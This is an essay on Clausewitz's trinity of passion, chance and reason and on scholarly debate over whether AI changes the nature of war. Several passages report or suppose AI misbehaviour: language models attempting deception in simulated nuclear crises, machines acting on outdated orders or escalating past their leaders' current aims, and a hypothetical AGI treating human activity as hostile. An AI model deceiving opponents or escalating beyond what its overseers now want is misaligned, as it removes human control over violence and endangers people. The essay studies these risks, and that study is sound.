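# Clausewitz's Trinity and Artificial Intelligence in War

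## What Clausewitz meant by the trinity

Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) was a Prussian officer who fought in the wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France, then spent most of the peace writing *On War* (*Vom Kriege*). He died before finishing the book, and his widow, Marie von Brühl, began publishing it in 1832. *Clausewitz in the Twenty-First Century* (Strachan and Herberg-Rothe, 2007) describes *On War* as the prism through which people have come to look at war. The first chapter of *On War* ends with a passage of about 300 words on what Clausewitz called war's "trinity". He thought every war was a changing mixture of passion, chance and reason. Many readers consider this the best short account of what all wars have in common, so strategists who disagree about whether artificial intelligence could fundamentally change war tend to start with this passage.

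The trinity appears in one short passage, and Clausewitz never used the idea again. Jan Willem Honig, a contributor to Strachan and Herberg-Rothe, thinks it looks almost like an afterthought, while Christopher Bassford, another contributor, thinks it ties the whole book together. In a note he left with the manuscript, Clausewitz wrote that he regarded only the first chapter, which contains the trinity, as finished. Michael Howard and Peter Paret, whose 1976 translation is the standard English text, dated the note to 1830, which would make the chapter close to his final view. Strachan (2022), in *Michael Howard and Clausewitz*, reports that other scholars date it to 1827, which would have left him time to revise a good deal more.

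### From war in theory to war in practice

Clausewitz begins the chapter, long before he reaches the trinity, by defining war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do one's will. He then asks what would follow if nothing else mattered. Each side would have to assume the other would use every means it had, so each would do the same, and both would increase their effort until neither could add more. He calls this absolute war, and explains that it seldom happens because real states do not fight with everything they have in a single instant, they know something about each other beforehand, and the loser can often hope to undo the result later.

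Strachan recounts that in a note of July 1827 Clausewitz divided actual wars into those that aim to overthrow the enemy and dictate the peace, and those that have smaller aims and end in negotiation. Clausewitz was not entirely consistent about this, since in Book VIII he allows that absolute war sometimes occurs in practice and had done so under the impact of the French Revolution.

Clausewitz argues that most wars stay short of the extreme largely because of their political purpose. A state that wants a border province will sacrifice less than a state fighting for its existence. This reasoning underlies his most famous line, that war is the continuation of policy by other means. Honig finds a gap in the argument. If one side limits its effort because its aim is small, the other can win by escalating, and Clausewitz gives no compelling reason why it should hold back. Policy alone therefore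 does not determine how violent a war becomes.

In *On War*, Clausewitz separates two motives for fighting. Hostile intention is the aim of harming or coercing an opponent, and hostile feeling is hatred or anger towards him. He based his definition of war on intention because every war has it, whereas a state may attack a people whom nobody at home particularly hates. But he thought it a fallacy to conclude that civilised states would one day wage war without feeling, and eventually stop fighting altogether because their governments could compare the strength of their armies, work out who would win, and settle accordingly. He called this a kind of "war by algebra" and wrote that theorists had begun to drift towards the idea when they learned otherwise from the wars against France. Bassford notes that even when violent emotion plays no part in starting a war, the experience of violence will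 provoke it, and it will then affect how people behave.

Clausewitz also dismissed one theory of operations as purely geometrical and "completely useless". Milevski (2026), in *Strategic Theory and Clausewitz's Trinitarian Test*, thinks Clausewitz caricatured his predecessors. He has some evidence for this, since Henry Lloyd, an eighteenth-century general with a strong interest in terrain, had himself complained that people who write about manoeuvres never think of the enemy. Whether or not he was fair to them, Clausewitz was arguing against any theory that treats war as a calculation with a known answer.

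### The passage itself

Clausewitz opens Section 28 by comparing war to a chameleon, because it changes somewhat in each case. He then writes that war as a whole forms a trinity of tendencies.

The first element is passion, which Clausewitz describes as "primordial violence, hatred, and enmity" and compares to a blind natural force. Bassford reads "violence" here as violent emotion, since physical violence can just as easily come from an army's routine or a cabinet's calculation.

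The next element is chance, the part that luck and likelihood play in any war, where "the creative spirit is free to roam". One side of chance is friction, Clausewitz's word for the danger, exertion, error and accident that make simple things hard in war. A battalion consists of individuals, and the least important of them can delay it or send it wrong. *Clausewitz's Wondrous Yet Paradoxical Trinity* (Cole, 2020) describes friction as what turns minor difficulties into nearly insurmountable ones. The other side is command judgement, the trained ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and decide, which Clausewitz called *coup d'œil* (French for "glance"). If a general could calculate a battle in advance, he would not need talent or courage. But a commander may come to enjoy the gamble for its own sake, and Clausewitz warns earlier in the chapter that war is no pastime.

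The last tendency is reason, meaning that war is subordinate to policy and serves as its instrument. The German *Politik* covers both "policy" and "politics", which Bassford distinguishes. The trinity's third element is policy, one side's reasoned effort to use its power for some purpose. Politics is the struggle among all the sides, which nobody controls and whose outcome is seldom what anyone intended.

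Clausewitz brings in people and institutions only after listing these. He links passion more to the people, chance more to the commander and his army, and reason more to the government. "More" is the literal sense of his word *mehr*, which Howard and Paret translate as "mainly". *Reclaiming the Clausewitzian Trinity* (Villacres and Bassford, 1995) stressed "mainly" to show that the link was loose. By 2007 Bassford thought even "mainly" made the link too tight. Governments also act from passion, generals also reason, and in many societies the public expects a say in policy.

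Clausewitz then compares the tendencies to three codes of law, deep-rooted and variable in strength. In his view, a theory that ignores one of them, or fixes the relationship between them, would be useless. In Howard and Paret's translation, he asks for a theory that keeps a balance among the three, "like an object suspended between three magnets". The image comes from a physical demonstration in which a pendulum swinging over three magnets is drawn towards one, gathers speed, overshoots and comes under the pull of another. Cole explains that one can anticipate the general pattern of its movement but not its path, because a tiny difference at the start produces a large one later. "Balance" is therefore a slightly misleading word. Bassford prefers to say that theory must keep "floating" among the tendencies, and Milevski thinks Clausewitz is asking for a theory that gives each tendency its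 due, whatever its weight at a given moment.

### "Paradoxical", "remarkable" or "strange"

Many English readers know Clausewitz's trinity as "paradoxical", but he called it a *wunderliche Dreifaltigkeit*. *Dreifaltigkeit* is the ordinary German word for the Christian Trinity, and translators have struggled with *wunderliche*.

| Version | The trinity is | Chance makes war | Policy makes war |
|---|---|---|---|
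| Graham, 1873 | "wonderful" | "a free activity of the soul" | a matter belonging "purely to the reason" |
| Jolles, 1943 | "strange" | "a free activity of the emotions" | a matter of "pure intelligence" |
| Howard and Paret, 1976 | "remarkable" (later "paradoxical") | a place where "the creative spirit is free to roam" | "subject to reason alone" |
| Bassford, 2007 | "fascinating" | as Howard and Paret | "subject to pure reason" |

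Howard and Paret first used "remarkable" and later changed it to "paradoxical". Villacres and Bassford quote the 1976 edition, which has "remarkable", and Bassford dates the change to the 1984 edition. Antulio Echevarria, a Clausewitz scholar and former US Army officer, mistakenly gives the reverse order in Military Strategy Magazine.

The translation of *wunderlich* affects how people think about the three elements. "Remarkable" suggests almost nothing about them. "Paradoxical" suggests that passion, chance and reason contradict each other, and Echevarria objects that they need not. Clausewitz thought that government, army and people worked together in Napoleon's France, which made the French far more dangerous, whereas in the Prussia of 1806 the people were indifferent, the generals stale and the government directionless. Holmes (2022), in *Clausewitz's "Strange Trinity" and the Dysfunctionality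 of War*, finds from the dictionary that *wunderlich* meant odd or alien by Clausewitz's day. Holmes considers the trinity strange because its tendencies compete for power, with policy winning only some of the time, whereas the persons of the Holy Trinity share one power. Howard himself said late in life that he might settle for "amazing".

Holmes is probably right about the word, but his picture of constant rivalry goes further than the passage requires, since tendencies of variable strength can align as well as conflict. The wording of the third element matters at least as much as the adjective. Bassford says that war cannot be subject to reason "alone" if two other forces also act on it.

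### Three tendencies or three institutions

A generation of American officers understood the trinity differently, as the people, the army and the government. They took this reading from Harry Summers, a US Army colonel whose *On Strategy* (1982) blamed defeat in Vietnam on the gap that had opened between the three. Howard sometimes described the trinity in the same way. This reading was useful as a lesson about Vietnam, and it turned Clausewitz's description into advice that a country must keep the three in balance to avoid defeat.

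It also made Clausewitz easier to criticize. The Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld argued in *The Transformation of War* (1991) that Clausewitz's scheme assumes that states make war, with a government to direct it, an army to fight it and a people to support it. Guerrillas, militias and terrorist groups do not have these separate parts. If such groups came to do most of the fighting, as van Creveld expected, war would no longer be "trinitarian" and Clausewitz would be out of date.

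Bassford replies that the words "people", "army" and "government" do not appear in the paragraph that lists the trinity's components, but come later as illustration. He also doubts that irregular forces fall outside even the institutional version, because any group organised enough to wage war has some kind of leadership, fighters and a popular base.

Villacres and Bassford applied the three tendencies to the war in Bosnia, which was still going on. Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, stirred up ethnic hatred for the rational purpose of staying in power, then lost control of it. When Bosnian Serb atrocities began to threaten his position, he cut off support, and the Bosnian Serb army carried on without him, dependent on its own skill and luck. Passion, chance and reason describe these events fairly well, but it would have been hard to fit so many players into a chart of governments, armies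 and peoples.

The textual reply answers van Creveld's objection as a criticism of Clausewitz. The institutions still matter, because the tendencies must act through someone. The Strategy Bridge's *Disruption in the Trinity* contrasts Strachan, who holds that the people, army and government are elements of the state and not of war, with Echevarria, who thinks it equally wrong to ignore them. But the reply has a drawback, because the three tendencies are so general that it is hard to imagine a war that would contradict them.

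### Nature and character

Strategists usually distinguish between the character of war and its nature. The character of war is how people fight in a given time and place, and everyone agrees that it changes. The nature of war is what all wars have in common and makes them war, and most followers of Clausewitz hold that it does not change. On this view, the colour of Clausewitz's chameleon is war's character and the trinity is its nature.

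Clausewitz wrote that war changes its *Natur* (nature) from case to case, though Jolles translates the word as "character" and Howard and Paret as "characteristics". Strachan and Herberg-Rothe distinguish the nature of a particular war, which varies a little, from the nature of war in general, which the trinity describes. That is a sensible interpretation, but Echevarria argues in the same volume that sweeping changes in war's character can alter its nature too. His example is the "war on terror", which might not be war in Clausewitz's sense because it is against a way of fighting and has no specific enemy to defeat in pursuit of a policy.

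Because the tendencies vary in strength, the trinity still holds when a change makes one of them weak. It would fail only if one of them disappeared. Clausewitz never lists the conditions under which that would happen, though his argument implies them.

Passion would be absent from a war only if nobody on any side, including the people under attack, felt hatred either beforehand or in response to the fighting. Cold-blooded governments and soldiers who felt nothing towards the enemy would not be enough. Villacres and Bassford stress that the trinity exists on all sides of a conflict, so one side's indifference is little evidence that passion is absent.

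Chance would disappear only if the course of the war could be known in advance, including the enemy's choices and every breakdown. Better information for one side only improves its odds. If both sides had perfect foresight, they would have little reason to fight, as in war by algebra. Command judgement is easier to lose than chance. An army that acted entirely by fixed drill would still have accidents, but nobody would use judgement in responding to them.

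Reason is the hardest of the three tendencies to rule out, because bad policy still counts as policy. Clausewitz knew that governments err and that rulers serve their own vanity, but he considered this beside the point. Policy can also lose control without ceasing to be one of the three tendencies; on Holmes's account, passion and the love of risk overrule it much of the time. Reason would be absent only from fighting that served no political community's purpose, not even a foolish or corrupt one.

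## The case that AI changes the nature of war

Most of the weapons that strategists said would transform war changed only its character. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy and psychology at King's College London, thinks AI could also change war's nature, because for the first time something other than a human mind would make decisions about violence. He makes this argument in his book *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) and more briefly in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an article in the journal *Survival*.

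### Strategy as the work of human minds

Horses, gunpowder, steam and tanks each changed how people fought, but Payne thinks they did not change what he calls the psychological essence of conflict, "the prosecution of strategy by evolved, embodied and encultured human minds".

Payne thinks war was a constant threat to early humans and favoured those who could live in large groups, where they had to work out what friends and enemies were thinking. This ability, which psychologists call theory of mind, lets a commander guess an enemy's plan and deceive him. An embodied mind is also affected by hormones, fatigue and emotions, and much of its thinking is unconscious. T. Greer, who reviewed Payne's book for The Strategy Bridge, gives the example of anger, which makes people more certain of their beliefs. Culture and social standing also affect what people will fight over. Greer cites a Vietnam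 War memo, quoted in an earlier book of Payne's, in which an American official estimated that avoiding humiliation was 70% of the reason for escalating.

Greer questions the evolutionary story. Archaeologists have found much less evidence of war from the Pleistocene, when humans evolved, than from later periods, and the psychology Payne relies on may describe mainly Westerners. Neither problem weakens the claim about AI much, because Payne's argument needs only that human strategists share something a machine lacks. Payne later allowed, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?*, that people might have learned to infer what others were thinking while hunting or raising children.

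It is harder to say whether human decision-making belongs to the nature of war. Every war so far has had human decision-makers, but they may not be essential to war. Clausewitz linked passion, chance and reason mainly to the people, the commander with his army, and the government, all of them human. He never considered whether passion, chance and reason would still make up war if a machine did some of the judging. Payne reads Clausewitz as an early psychologist, for whom command judgement and emotion were workings of the human mind. On that reading, a machine that takes over the judging changes what Clausewitz was describing. Someone who reads the trinity as a list of forces could accept everything Payne says about machines and still deny that war's nature has changed.

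### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the earlier weapon most likely to have changed the nature of war. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist and interpreter of Clausewitz, reportedly said when he heard of the bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. The political scientist Robert Jervis later gave a more careful version of this view. Conventional defences work by denying an enemy his objective. But once two states had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, the side losing a war could still destroy the other, so each came to depend on the threat of punishment.

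Payne accepts that this was a large change but thinks it was one of proportion. States had punished their enemies before 1945, and nuclear powers still deny their enemies targets by hardening and hiding what they want to protect. Above all, leaders still had to judge how far a frightened or angry opponent would go. In the 1950s and 1960s, some theorists hoped to reduce this guesswork with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They wanted governments to threaten and use force in calculated steps, without panic or overreaction.

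The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 bore little resemblance to this. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had put nuclear missiles in Cuba and misjudged how the United States would respond. Payne finds fear and confusion in the tapes of ExComm, the committee of advisers that President John F. Kennedy convened to decide what to do. Its members argued from historical memory as well as calculation. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, compared a surprise attack on Cuba to Pearl Harbor, while Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, compared anything less than an attack to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Payne concludes that AI can take the emotion out of strategy, which game theory could not do. He calls this AI's "true radicalism" and perhaps its greatest risk.

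The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that emotion shaped nuclear decisions, but weaker evidence that it made them safer, because LeMay was subject to emotion as much as Kennedy was and wanted to bomb. Payne writes that human biases became a grave threat once people had nuclear weapons, and that there is no reason to assume machines would be safer, but he does not quite claim that emotion made the decisions safer.

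### Attack, defence and the fear of loss

Clausewitz held that defence is the stronger form of war. Payne thinks the reason is partly psychological. People are loss averse, meaning they value what they have more than something of equal worth they might gain, and they gamble more when they are losing.

Payne argued in 2018 that AI would help the attacker, partly through its speed and partly because machines would lack the human tendency to risk more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. This tendency gives the defence a psychological advantage. For example, two commanders might dispute a province, and each can either settle for half of it or fight for an even chance of all or nothing. Both options yield the same amount of land on average, but the commander who already thinks of the province as his own sees the settlement as a loss and will tend to fight, while the one who hopes to acquire it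 sees a gain and will tend to accept.

This is probably the weakest of his predictions. Clausewitz also credited the defender with the benefits of ground and of waiting, which a machine without loss aversion would not remove. A government that dreads losing a province can also order its machines to hold it at any cost, so its fear would still shape how they fight. And Payne (2025) found in *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk* that language models often show human-like framing effects. Even if the prediction were right, a shift in favour of attack would change the character of war, not its nature, because the trinity does not depend on which side has the advantage.

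### Orders that go out of date

Governments have always faced a principal–agent problem with their generals, and generals with their subordinates. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, Payne said AI puts the problem "on steroids". A commander can imagine how a human subordinate will react to a surprise, because their minds work in much the same way. This is far harder with a machine, which may also act before anyone can correct it.

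People's aims in a war also change, and Payne observes that they often do not know what they want from it, or how badly they want it, until the fighting has started. A machine could therefore act on what they wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want later, and it might choose different targets in each case.

During the Cuban missile crisis, preparing a strike was separate from deciding to launch it. On 23 October 1962 Kennedy approved a plan for responding to an attack on the U-2 spy planes photographing Cuba. If there was clear evidence of hostile action, he could expect a recommendation to retaliate immediately against the anti-aircraft missile site most likely to be responsible, according to minutes held by the JFK Library. Eight aircraft stood ready to destroy such sites within two hours, but the president would make the decision, according to the Office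 of the Historian's memorandum of the meeting.

Four days later a missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. At ExComm's meeting that afternoon, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended attacking anyone who fired on American planes. Kennedy put off the decision until the next day, when he would know whether the firing had continued and how Moscow had answered a message he was sending through the United Nations. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later read out a report that the pilot was dead and urged a strike on the site the following day. Kennedy resisted pressure to act immediately, and that night his brother met the Soviet ambassador and reached the outline of a settlement. The Soviet Union would withdraw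 its missiles, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and secretly agree to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

Now suppose that on 23 October Kennedy had given the plan to a machine, with orders to destroy the responsible site if hostile fire brought down a U-2. On 27 October the machine confirms that a missile hit the plane, identifies the likeliest site and sends the aircraft. Its information is correct and it has followed its orders exactly. But Kennedy now wants to give Khrushchev time to reply, and bombing a Soviet missile battery could wreck the negotiations. If the machine followed his current wishes, it would wait. To act on his future wishes, it would have to predict whether he would regret striking or holding back, and his own advisers disagreed about that. The Historical Association's *Black Saturday* (2010) judges that retaliation under the agreed policy could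 well have set off a world war.

The example is a warning about delegation, and only partly about AI. A crude automatic trigger would have done the same damage, and so might an officer with firm orders. Kennedy avoided the danger by keeping the decision for himself, and a government using AI could do the same. Payne fears that governments will find this difficult, because keeping a person involved takes time that a faster enemy would use. In the Carnegie Council interview, he also cites a wargame run by the research organisation RAND, in which players imagined that the United States and China both had autonomous systems. As he remembers it, the players escalated quickly because each side assumed that the other had left more to its machines. No computers took part, so the game is evidence only of how people may behave when they believe machines are in charge.

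Payne's most serious prediction is that war could lose the limits that each side's political purpose normally sets. These limits may fail if a machine misjudges the aims of the people it serves. A machine instructed to protect a state's credibility might keep escalating after the state's leaders had decided that credibility was no longer worth fighting for. People in that position often settle for an outcome that is good enough, but Payne says AI systems do not readily do so.

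This prediction concerns reason, but it does not show that reason would disappear. The machine in the Cuban example still serves a political purpose, though an old one, and for Clausewitz a bad policy was still a policy. A machine could also err towards restraint. Payne points out that a machine with no interest in prestige might ignore a provocation that would have led people to fight.

### What *I, Warbot* added

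In *I, Warbot* (2021), Payne paid more attention to what machines could not do. Salisbury's *Warbots* (2021) explains that Payne drew on three kinds of creativity distinguished by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. Exploratory creativity searches for new possibilities within a set of rules, combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways, and transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Payne thought machines excelled at exploring and could at least appear to combine ideas, but could not transform a problem.

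That made AI systems strong in tactics, where the task is often well defined, and weak in strategy, where someone must first decide what the task is and work out what the enemy is thinking. Hoffman (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, quotes Payne as saying they would make "incredible combatants, but limited strategists". The principal–agent problem remained even in tactics. One of Payne's three rules for a "warbot" is that it should understand its commander's intentions and work creatively to achieve them. Salisbury notes that this is difficult because a machine that keeps checking its orders is slow, while one that improvises may do something its commander never wanted.

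Payne also wrote that war would remain something "done by and to humans". Hoffman takes him to mean that autonomous systems are unlikely to change war's nature. Payne said the opposite in the Carnegie Council interview, a few months after the book came out. He divided the nature of war into two parts. War would remain violence between groups of people, with emotion and chance, for a long time. But its decision-making would change, beginning with small tactical choices and perhaps reaching the operational level, where commanders combine many engagements into a campaign. He expected people to keep a role in strategy for the rest of his life. He thought there would have to be a firebreak somewhere between tactics and strategy, but he was not sure where.

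So Payne only partly retreated from his 2018 position. He narrowed the claim to decision-making and was more explicit about how much would stay human, but still maintained that AI would change war's nature. Some of this caution was already in the *Survival* article, which gave AI an immediate role mainly in tactics. The concession matters for the trinity because, if war keeps its emotion and chance, AI can affect only the command judgement that people exercise within chance and the way reason controls the fighting.

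His low opinion of machine strategists did not last. He describes in the Engelsberg Ideas essay, written after ChatGPT appeared, how he asked a language model whose training data ended in the summer of 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine. It answered "likely" nine times out of ten, partly because of its reading of Vladimir Putin's personality. One informal trial by someone who knew the outcome proves little, but Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, has since found that language models attempted deception and reasoned about their opponents' beliefs in simulated nuclear crises. Better machine strategists make the 2018 prediction more plausible, because governments may want to use them above the tactical level. But they have learned from human writing, which makes them less alien than the machine Payne had imagined and weakens one of the prediction's premises.

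### Artificial general intelligence and the trinity

Ares Compagnoni's *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (2023) responded to *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (Alloui-Cros, 2022), which had concluded that AI does not change the nature of war. Compagnoni agreed about the systems that existed at the time, but asked whether an AGI approaching consciousness and an intelligence far beyond any human's would change it.

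Compagnoni doubts that fighting among such machines would count as war. Two perfectly rational AGI commanders might calculate the result of a battle and destroy their own resources accordingly instead of fighting. A machine that attacked people for no purpose of its own would be an "unnatural disaster", and AGIs might not wage war on humans, just as humans do not wage war on apes. He concludes that an "AGI-war" would have a different nature from human war. His challenge to the trinity therefore rests mainly on wars that people still fight, with an AGI taking part.

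On chance, Compagnoni argues that such an AGI would come close to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of everything and can therefore calculate the future. The AGI would adjust to events at once and face almost no friction, and a gifted commander would have nothing to contribute. He regards this as war by algebra and incompatible with the trinity.

He then concedes that perfect knowledge is impossible in practice, because war is nonlinear and no representation of it exactly matches reality. In some nonlinear systems, such as a pendulum swinging over three magnets, small errors grow very fast. Suppose the error in a machine's model of a campaign starts at one part in a thousand and doubles every day. After ten days it has grown 1,024 times and is about as large as the quantity the machine predicts. Making the first measurement a thousand times more precise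 would add only ten more days. The doubling rate is invented and no real war would keep to it, but the example shows why even enormous gains in intelligence may extend foresight only a little. An enemy with its own AGI would make prediction harder still, because each machine would have to anticipate another that was anticipating it.

The concession refutes the claim that chance could vanish. Compagnoni falls back on saying that an AGI would suffer no friction "compared to humans". That may well be true, but an AGI could have an advantage over human commanders and still face a great deal of chance. AI is more likely to displace commanders' judgement than to eliminate chance, because governments might stop consulting generals if a machine's guesses were consistently better.

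Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, reject even that possibility. They argue that command requires abduction, or inferring the best explanation from limited evidence, whereas machine learning generalises from examples, and that more data or computing power cannot turn one into the other. But they were writing about narrow AI, and language models now form and revise theories about an opponent's intentions, so this barrier seems unlikely to be permanent. The objection from nonlinearity is stronger because it applies however well a machine reasons.

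Compagnoni's argument about policy depends on speed rather than near-perfect foresight. He assumes that a conscious AGI could control its own means and hold back, and he worries more about people who control a superintelligent machine that is not conscious. If each side expects the other's machine to attack relentlessly, each must prepare its own to do the same, and the violence may accelerate before any government can intervene. People could program political limits into the machines in advance, but policy would have less influence once the war had begun. This is Payne's problem of the outdated order on a larger scale. Such an escalation requires only fast machines and frightened governments, so it could happen well before AGI. But a government that sets the limits beforehand has still made policy, even if it later finds them badly chosen.

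That leaves passion, which Compagnoni did not expect to be the part of the trinity that survived. He suggests that an AGI might value itself so highly that it saw any human activity as hostile and lived in permanent "AI-fear", a kind of hyper-rational passion. This is very speculative, and he admits that nobody knows whether an AGI would want anything beyond its own defence. A simpler reason to expect passion to last is that people would still be among the victims. Their anger would also get in the way of war by algebra. Two AGIs might agree on which side was going to win, but the people on the losing side could reject that conclusion and fight on.

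## The case that the trinity survives, perhaps in a new balance

Many soldiers and scholars think AI changes how people fight but not the nature of war. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre argues that AI may disrupt the character of war but war remains a human endeavour. Alloui-Cros, whom Compagnoni was answering, defended this view in the winter of 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. He even thought AI would bring out the human part of war, because people would see more clearly what machines could not do for them.

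### A tool in human hands

Alloui-Cros regards AI as a tool whose speed continues a long trend. Bows, muskets and ballistic missiles each let people strike sooner and from farther away, and AI now shortens the time for a decision. Landmines already act without a person, so autonomy in weapons is not new either. He adds that gunpowder and nuclear weapons made human decisions more important by raising the stakes, and cites the Cuban missile crisis as evidence.

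This argument depended heavily on the limits of AI in 2022. Alloui-Cros was writing about narrow AI, systems that excel at a single task, which he called "severely limited". He thought an enemy who worked out a machine's rules could easily predict and exploit it. A more flexible machine would avoid this problem, but humans would have less control over it and it would make more mistakes, so armies would use AI only for specific tactical jobs.

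Alloui-Cros reasoned that because a logical system can answer only a limited set of questions perfectly, its rate of correct answers must fall as its range grows. That does not follow. No system answers everything correctly, and no general does either, but a broad system can still make fewer mistakes than a narrow one. General-purpose language models have become more accurate while taking on more kinds of task. They do not follow a short list of rules that an enemy could learn, though an enemy can still look for inputs that fool them. Alloui-Cros was more convincing when he expected flexible machines to be harder to control, but that supports Payne's position more than his own.

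He also argued that a machine is never entirely separate from the human world, because people build it, choose its problem and describe that problem in their own terms and with their own biases. His favourite example is AlphaZero, a program that combined familiar chess principles in ways nobody had thought of. Leading players studied its games and, in his judgement, became better strategists. He hoped that AI would similarly sharpen commanders' *coup d'œil* by suggesting options to them.

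Framing effects in language models support the claim about bias. But a model that shares people's biases may not share their situation. It may have picked up the fear of loss from its training text without having anything of its own to lose. The hope of a lasting partnership seems less convincing. Alloui-Cros cites a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with computers beat grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs worked better with their machines. Chess engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. War is much less well defined than chess, so people may have something to add for longer, but the example no longer supports his hope.

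Alloui-Cros relies most on the claim that people still choose the course of a war. He considers whether AI might make war obsolete, since the historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars begin when one or both sides misjudge their relative power and will, and better calculation should mean fewer mistakes. He replies with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation and kill the citizens whom the simulation counts as casualties. Their war has lasted 500 years because it is so tidy that neither side has had a reason to stop. He concludes that people cannot hand over the ethics and politics of war, and that AI cannot compute dissent, morale or the will to resist.

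A language model can estimate whether a population is likely to fight on, and may do it well, so it is no longer safe to say that AI cannot compute morale. But predicting that other people will resist is different from resisting, so a narrower version of the claim still holds.

Alloui-Cros holds that AI does not change war's nature "as long as humans remain in control" and can accept or reject what the machine proposes. Payne could agree and still predict that this condition will fail. Alloui-Cros himself gives some reason to expect that when he discusses speed, because he mentions the fear that only pre-programmed machines will be able to respond to some attacks in time. In *War and Technology*, Strachan (2026) thinks new technology has so far changed how armies fight without overturning the principles of war, but he includes general AI among three developments that may now amount to a real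 revolution.

### A nature that varies

Echevarria (2017) argues in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature* that Clausewitz thought war's nature could vary, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros both write as if war had kept a single nature until now. In the second chapter of *On War*, which he revised between 1828 and 1830, Clausewitz called the nature of war "composite" and "variable". On Echevarria's reading, all wars share the elements of the trinity but in different mixtures, and a large enough shift in the mixture is a change in war's nature.

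Clausewitz's main example was the French Revolution, in which a change in who fought altered passion, command and policy together. In 1812 he and several other Prussian officers resigned rather than serve in a corps that Prussia had to provide for Napoleon, and he drafted a statement of their reasons. In it he described earlier wars as cautious, like a duel over a point of honour, and said ordinary people fought only when the state pressed them into service. The Revolution aroused the French public, and in 1793 the government put the whole citizenry at the disposal of the state. Citizen-soldiers fought with new enthusiasm, so Napoleon could take greater risks and try to destroy enemy armies instead of outmanoeuvring them. He could then pursue something close to conquest where earlier rulers had bargained.

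Echevarria thinks Clausewitz was unfair to the earlier wars. In his history of the Seven Years' War (1756–63), Frederick the Great put battle deaths across Europe at about 853,000. That figure may be too high, but losses on anything like that scale make the war hard to compare to a duel. The example still shows how a change in war's character could also change war's nature.

Part of the dispute over AI is therefore about the word "nature". If it means the list of elements, AI does not change war's nature unless passion, chance or reason disappears, and nobody has described a realistic war in which that happens. If it means the mixture of those elements, AI could change war's nature as the French Revolution did, without any new kind of mind. Payne also includes in war's nature the human minds that make the decisions. In a short war, machines might choose every target while both publics are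 furious and both governments still set the aims. Even if they agreed about everything that happened, someone who goes by the list would say that war's nature had not changed, Payne would say that it had, and Echevarria would ask how far the mixture had moved.

Clausewitz's text supports Echevarria's usage well, but that usage blurs the line between war's nature and its character. Echevarria says that war's nature changes only "every now and then" and gives no rule for telling when a shift is large enough to count as a change in nature. No definition can settle how far AI will move the mixture, or whether people will go on exercising judgement in war.

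### Government, people and armed forces

In *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (2017), Hoffman tried to work out how the balance among passion, chance and reason would shift. He asked whether strategists had set the standard too high by saying that war's nature changes only if one of these tendencies is eliminated. He expected all three to survive, but he also expected autonomous weapons to change how the government, the people and the armed forces affect one another.

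He expected AI to change the relationship between a government and its people mainly through propaganda. AI can produce more messages, faster, and tailor them to each recipient, so a government could use it to calm or inflame its own citizens, and a foreign government could do the same to them. Inflaming people may prove easier than calming them, as it did for Milosevic.

The tie between the people and the armed forces could weaken because fewer citizens would be in danger. Hoffman thought the public might lose interest in the services, and that soldiers who fought from a distance might stop seeing themselves as part of a profession that accepts risk. But he also noted that if people came to regard sending soldiers into combat as a failure of policy, a government would find it harder to fight any war that needed them.

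Cyberattacks and very fast missiles may leave governments so little time that they have to give their armed forces the authority to respond in advance of any attack, which weakens political direction. Hoffman did not expect political direction to vanish, because people would still direct wars, write the code and maintain the machines. But writing the code is a poor guarantee of political direction, because code can go out of date just as orders can.

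He thought these changes would together produce more "cabinet wars", which governments fight for interests their people barely care about, and that such wars could last longer because few families would lose anyone. Autonomous weapons might let governments leave the people out of war again, reversing much of the change Clausewitz saw in 1793, when the French Revolution brought them in.

### Would the public object less?

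Hoffman's prediction assumes that danger to soldiers makes the public reluctant to fight. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested this with a news story about a US plan to attack al Qaeda bases in Yemen. They randomly varied whether the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, and asked readers to rate the plan on a seven-point scale. They ran the experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and with 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, an online labour market.

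In the representative sample, the odds that a reader gave the plan the strongest support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. For example, if 40% of the drone group had given the strongest support, about 32% of the paratrooper group would have done so. This estimate adjusts for differences such as age and party. Without those adjustments, the odds were 21% lower, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. The gap was somewhat larger in the Mechanical Turk sample. Readers expected far fewer American casualties from drones but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths, so concern for soldiers probably explains the difference. Support was not clearly higher for drones than for crewed aircraft, which the story described as probably safe from the militants' weapons.

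Even this modest effect may not be real. Governments may choose drones where ground troops would be in special danger, so people who read about drones and people who read about troops may imagine different conflicts. In three further experiments, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, led readers to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support was then the same for drones and ground troops. *Prone to Drone*, based on another series of experiments, concludes that people saw drones as less risky and therefore supported force more. McDonald and Walsh's result deserves more weight, because their design removes an obvious source of error and Walsh was correcting his own earlier work.

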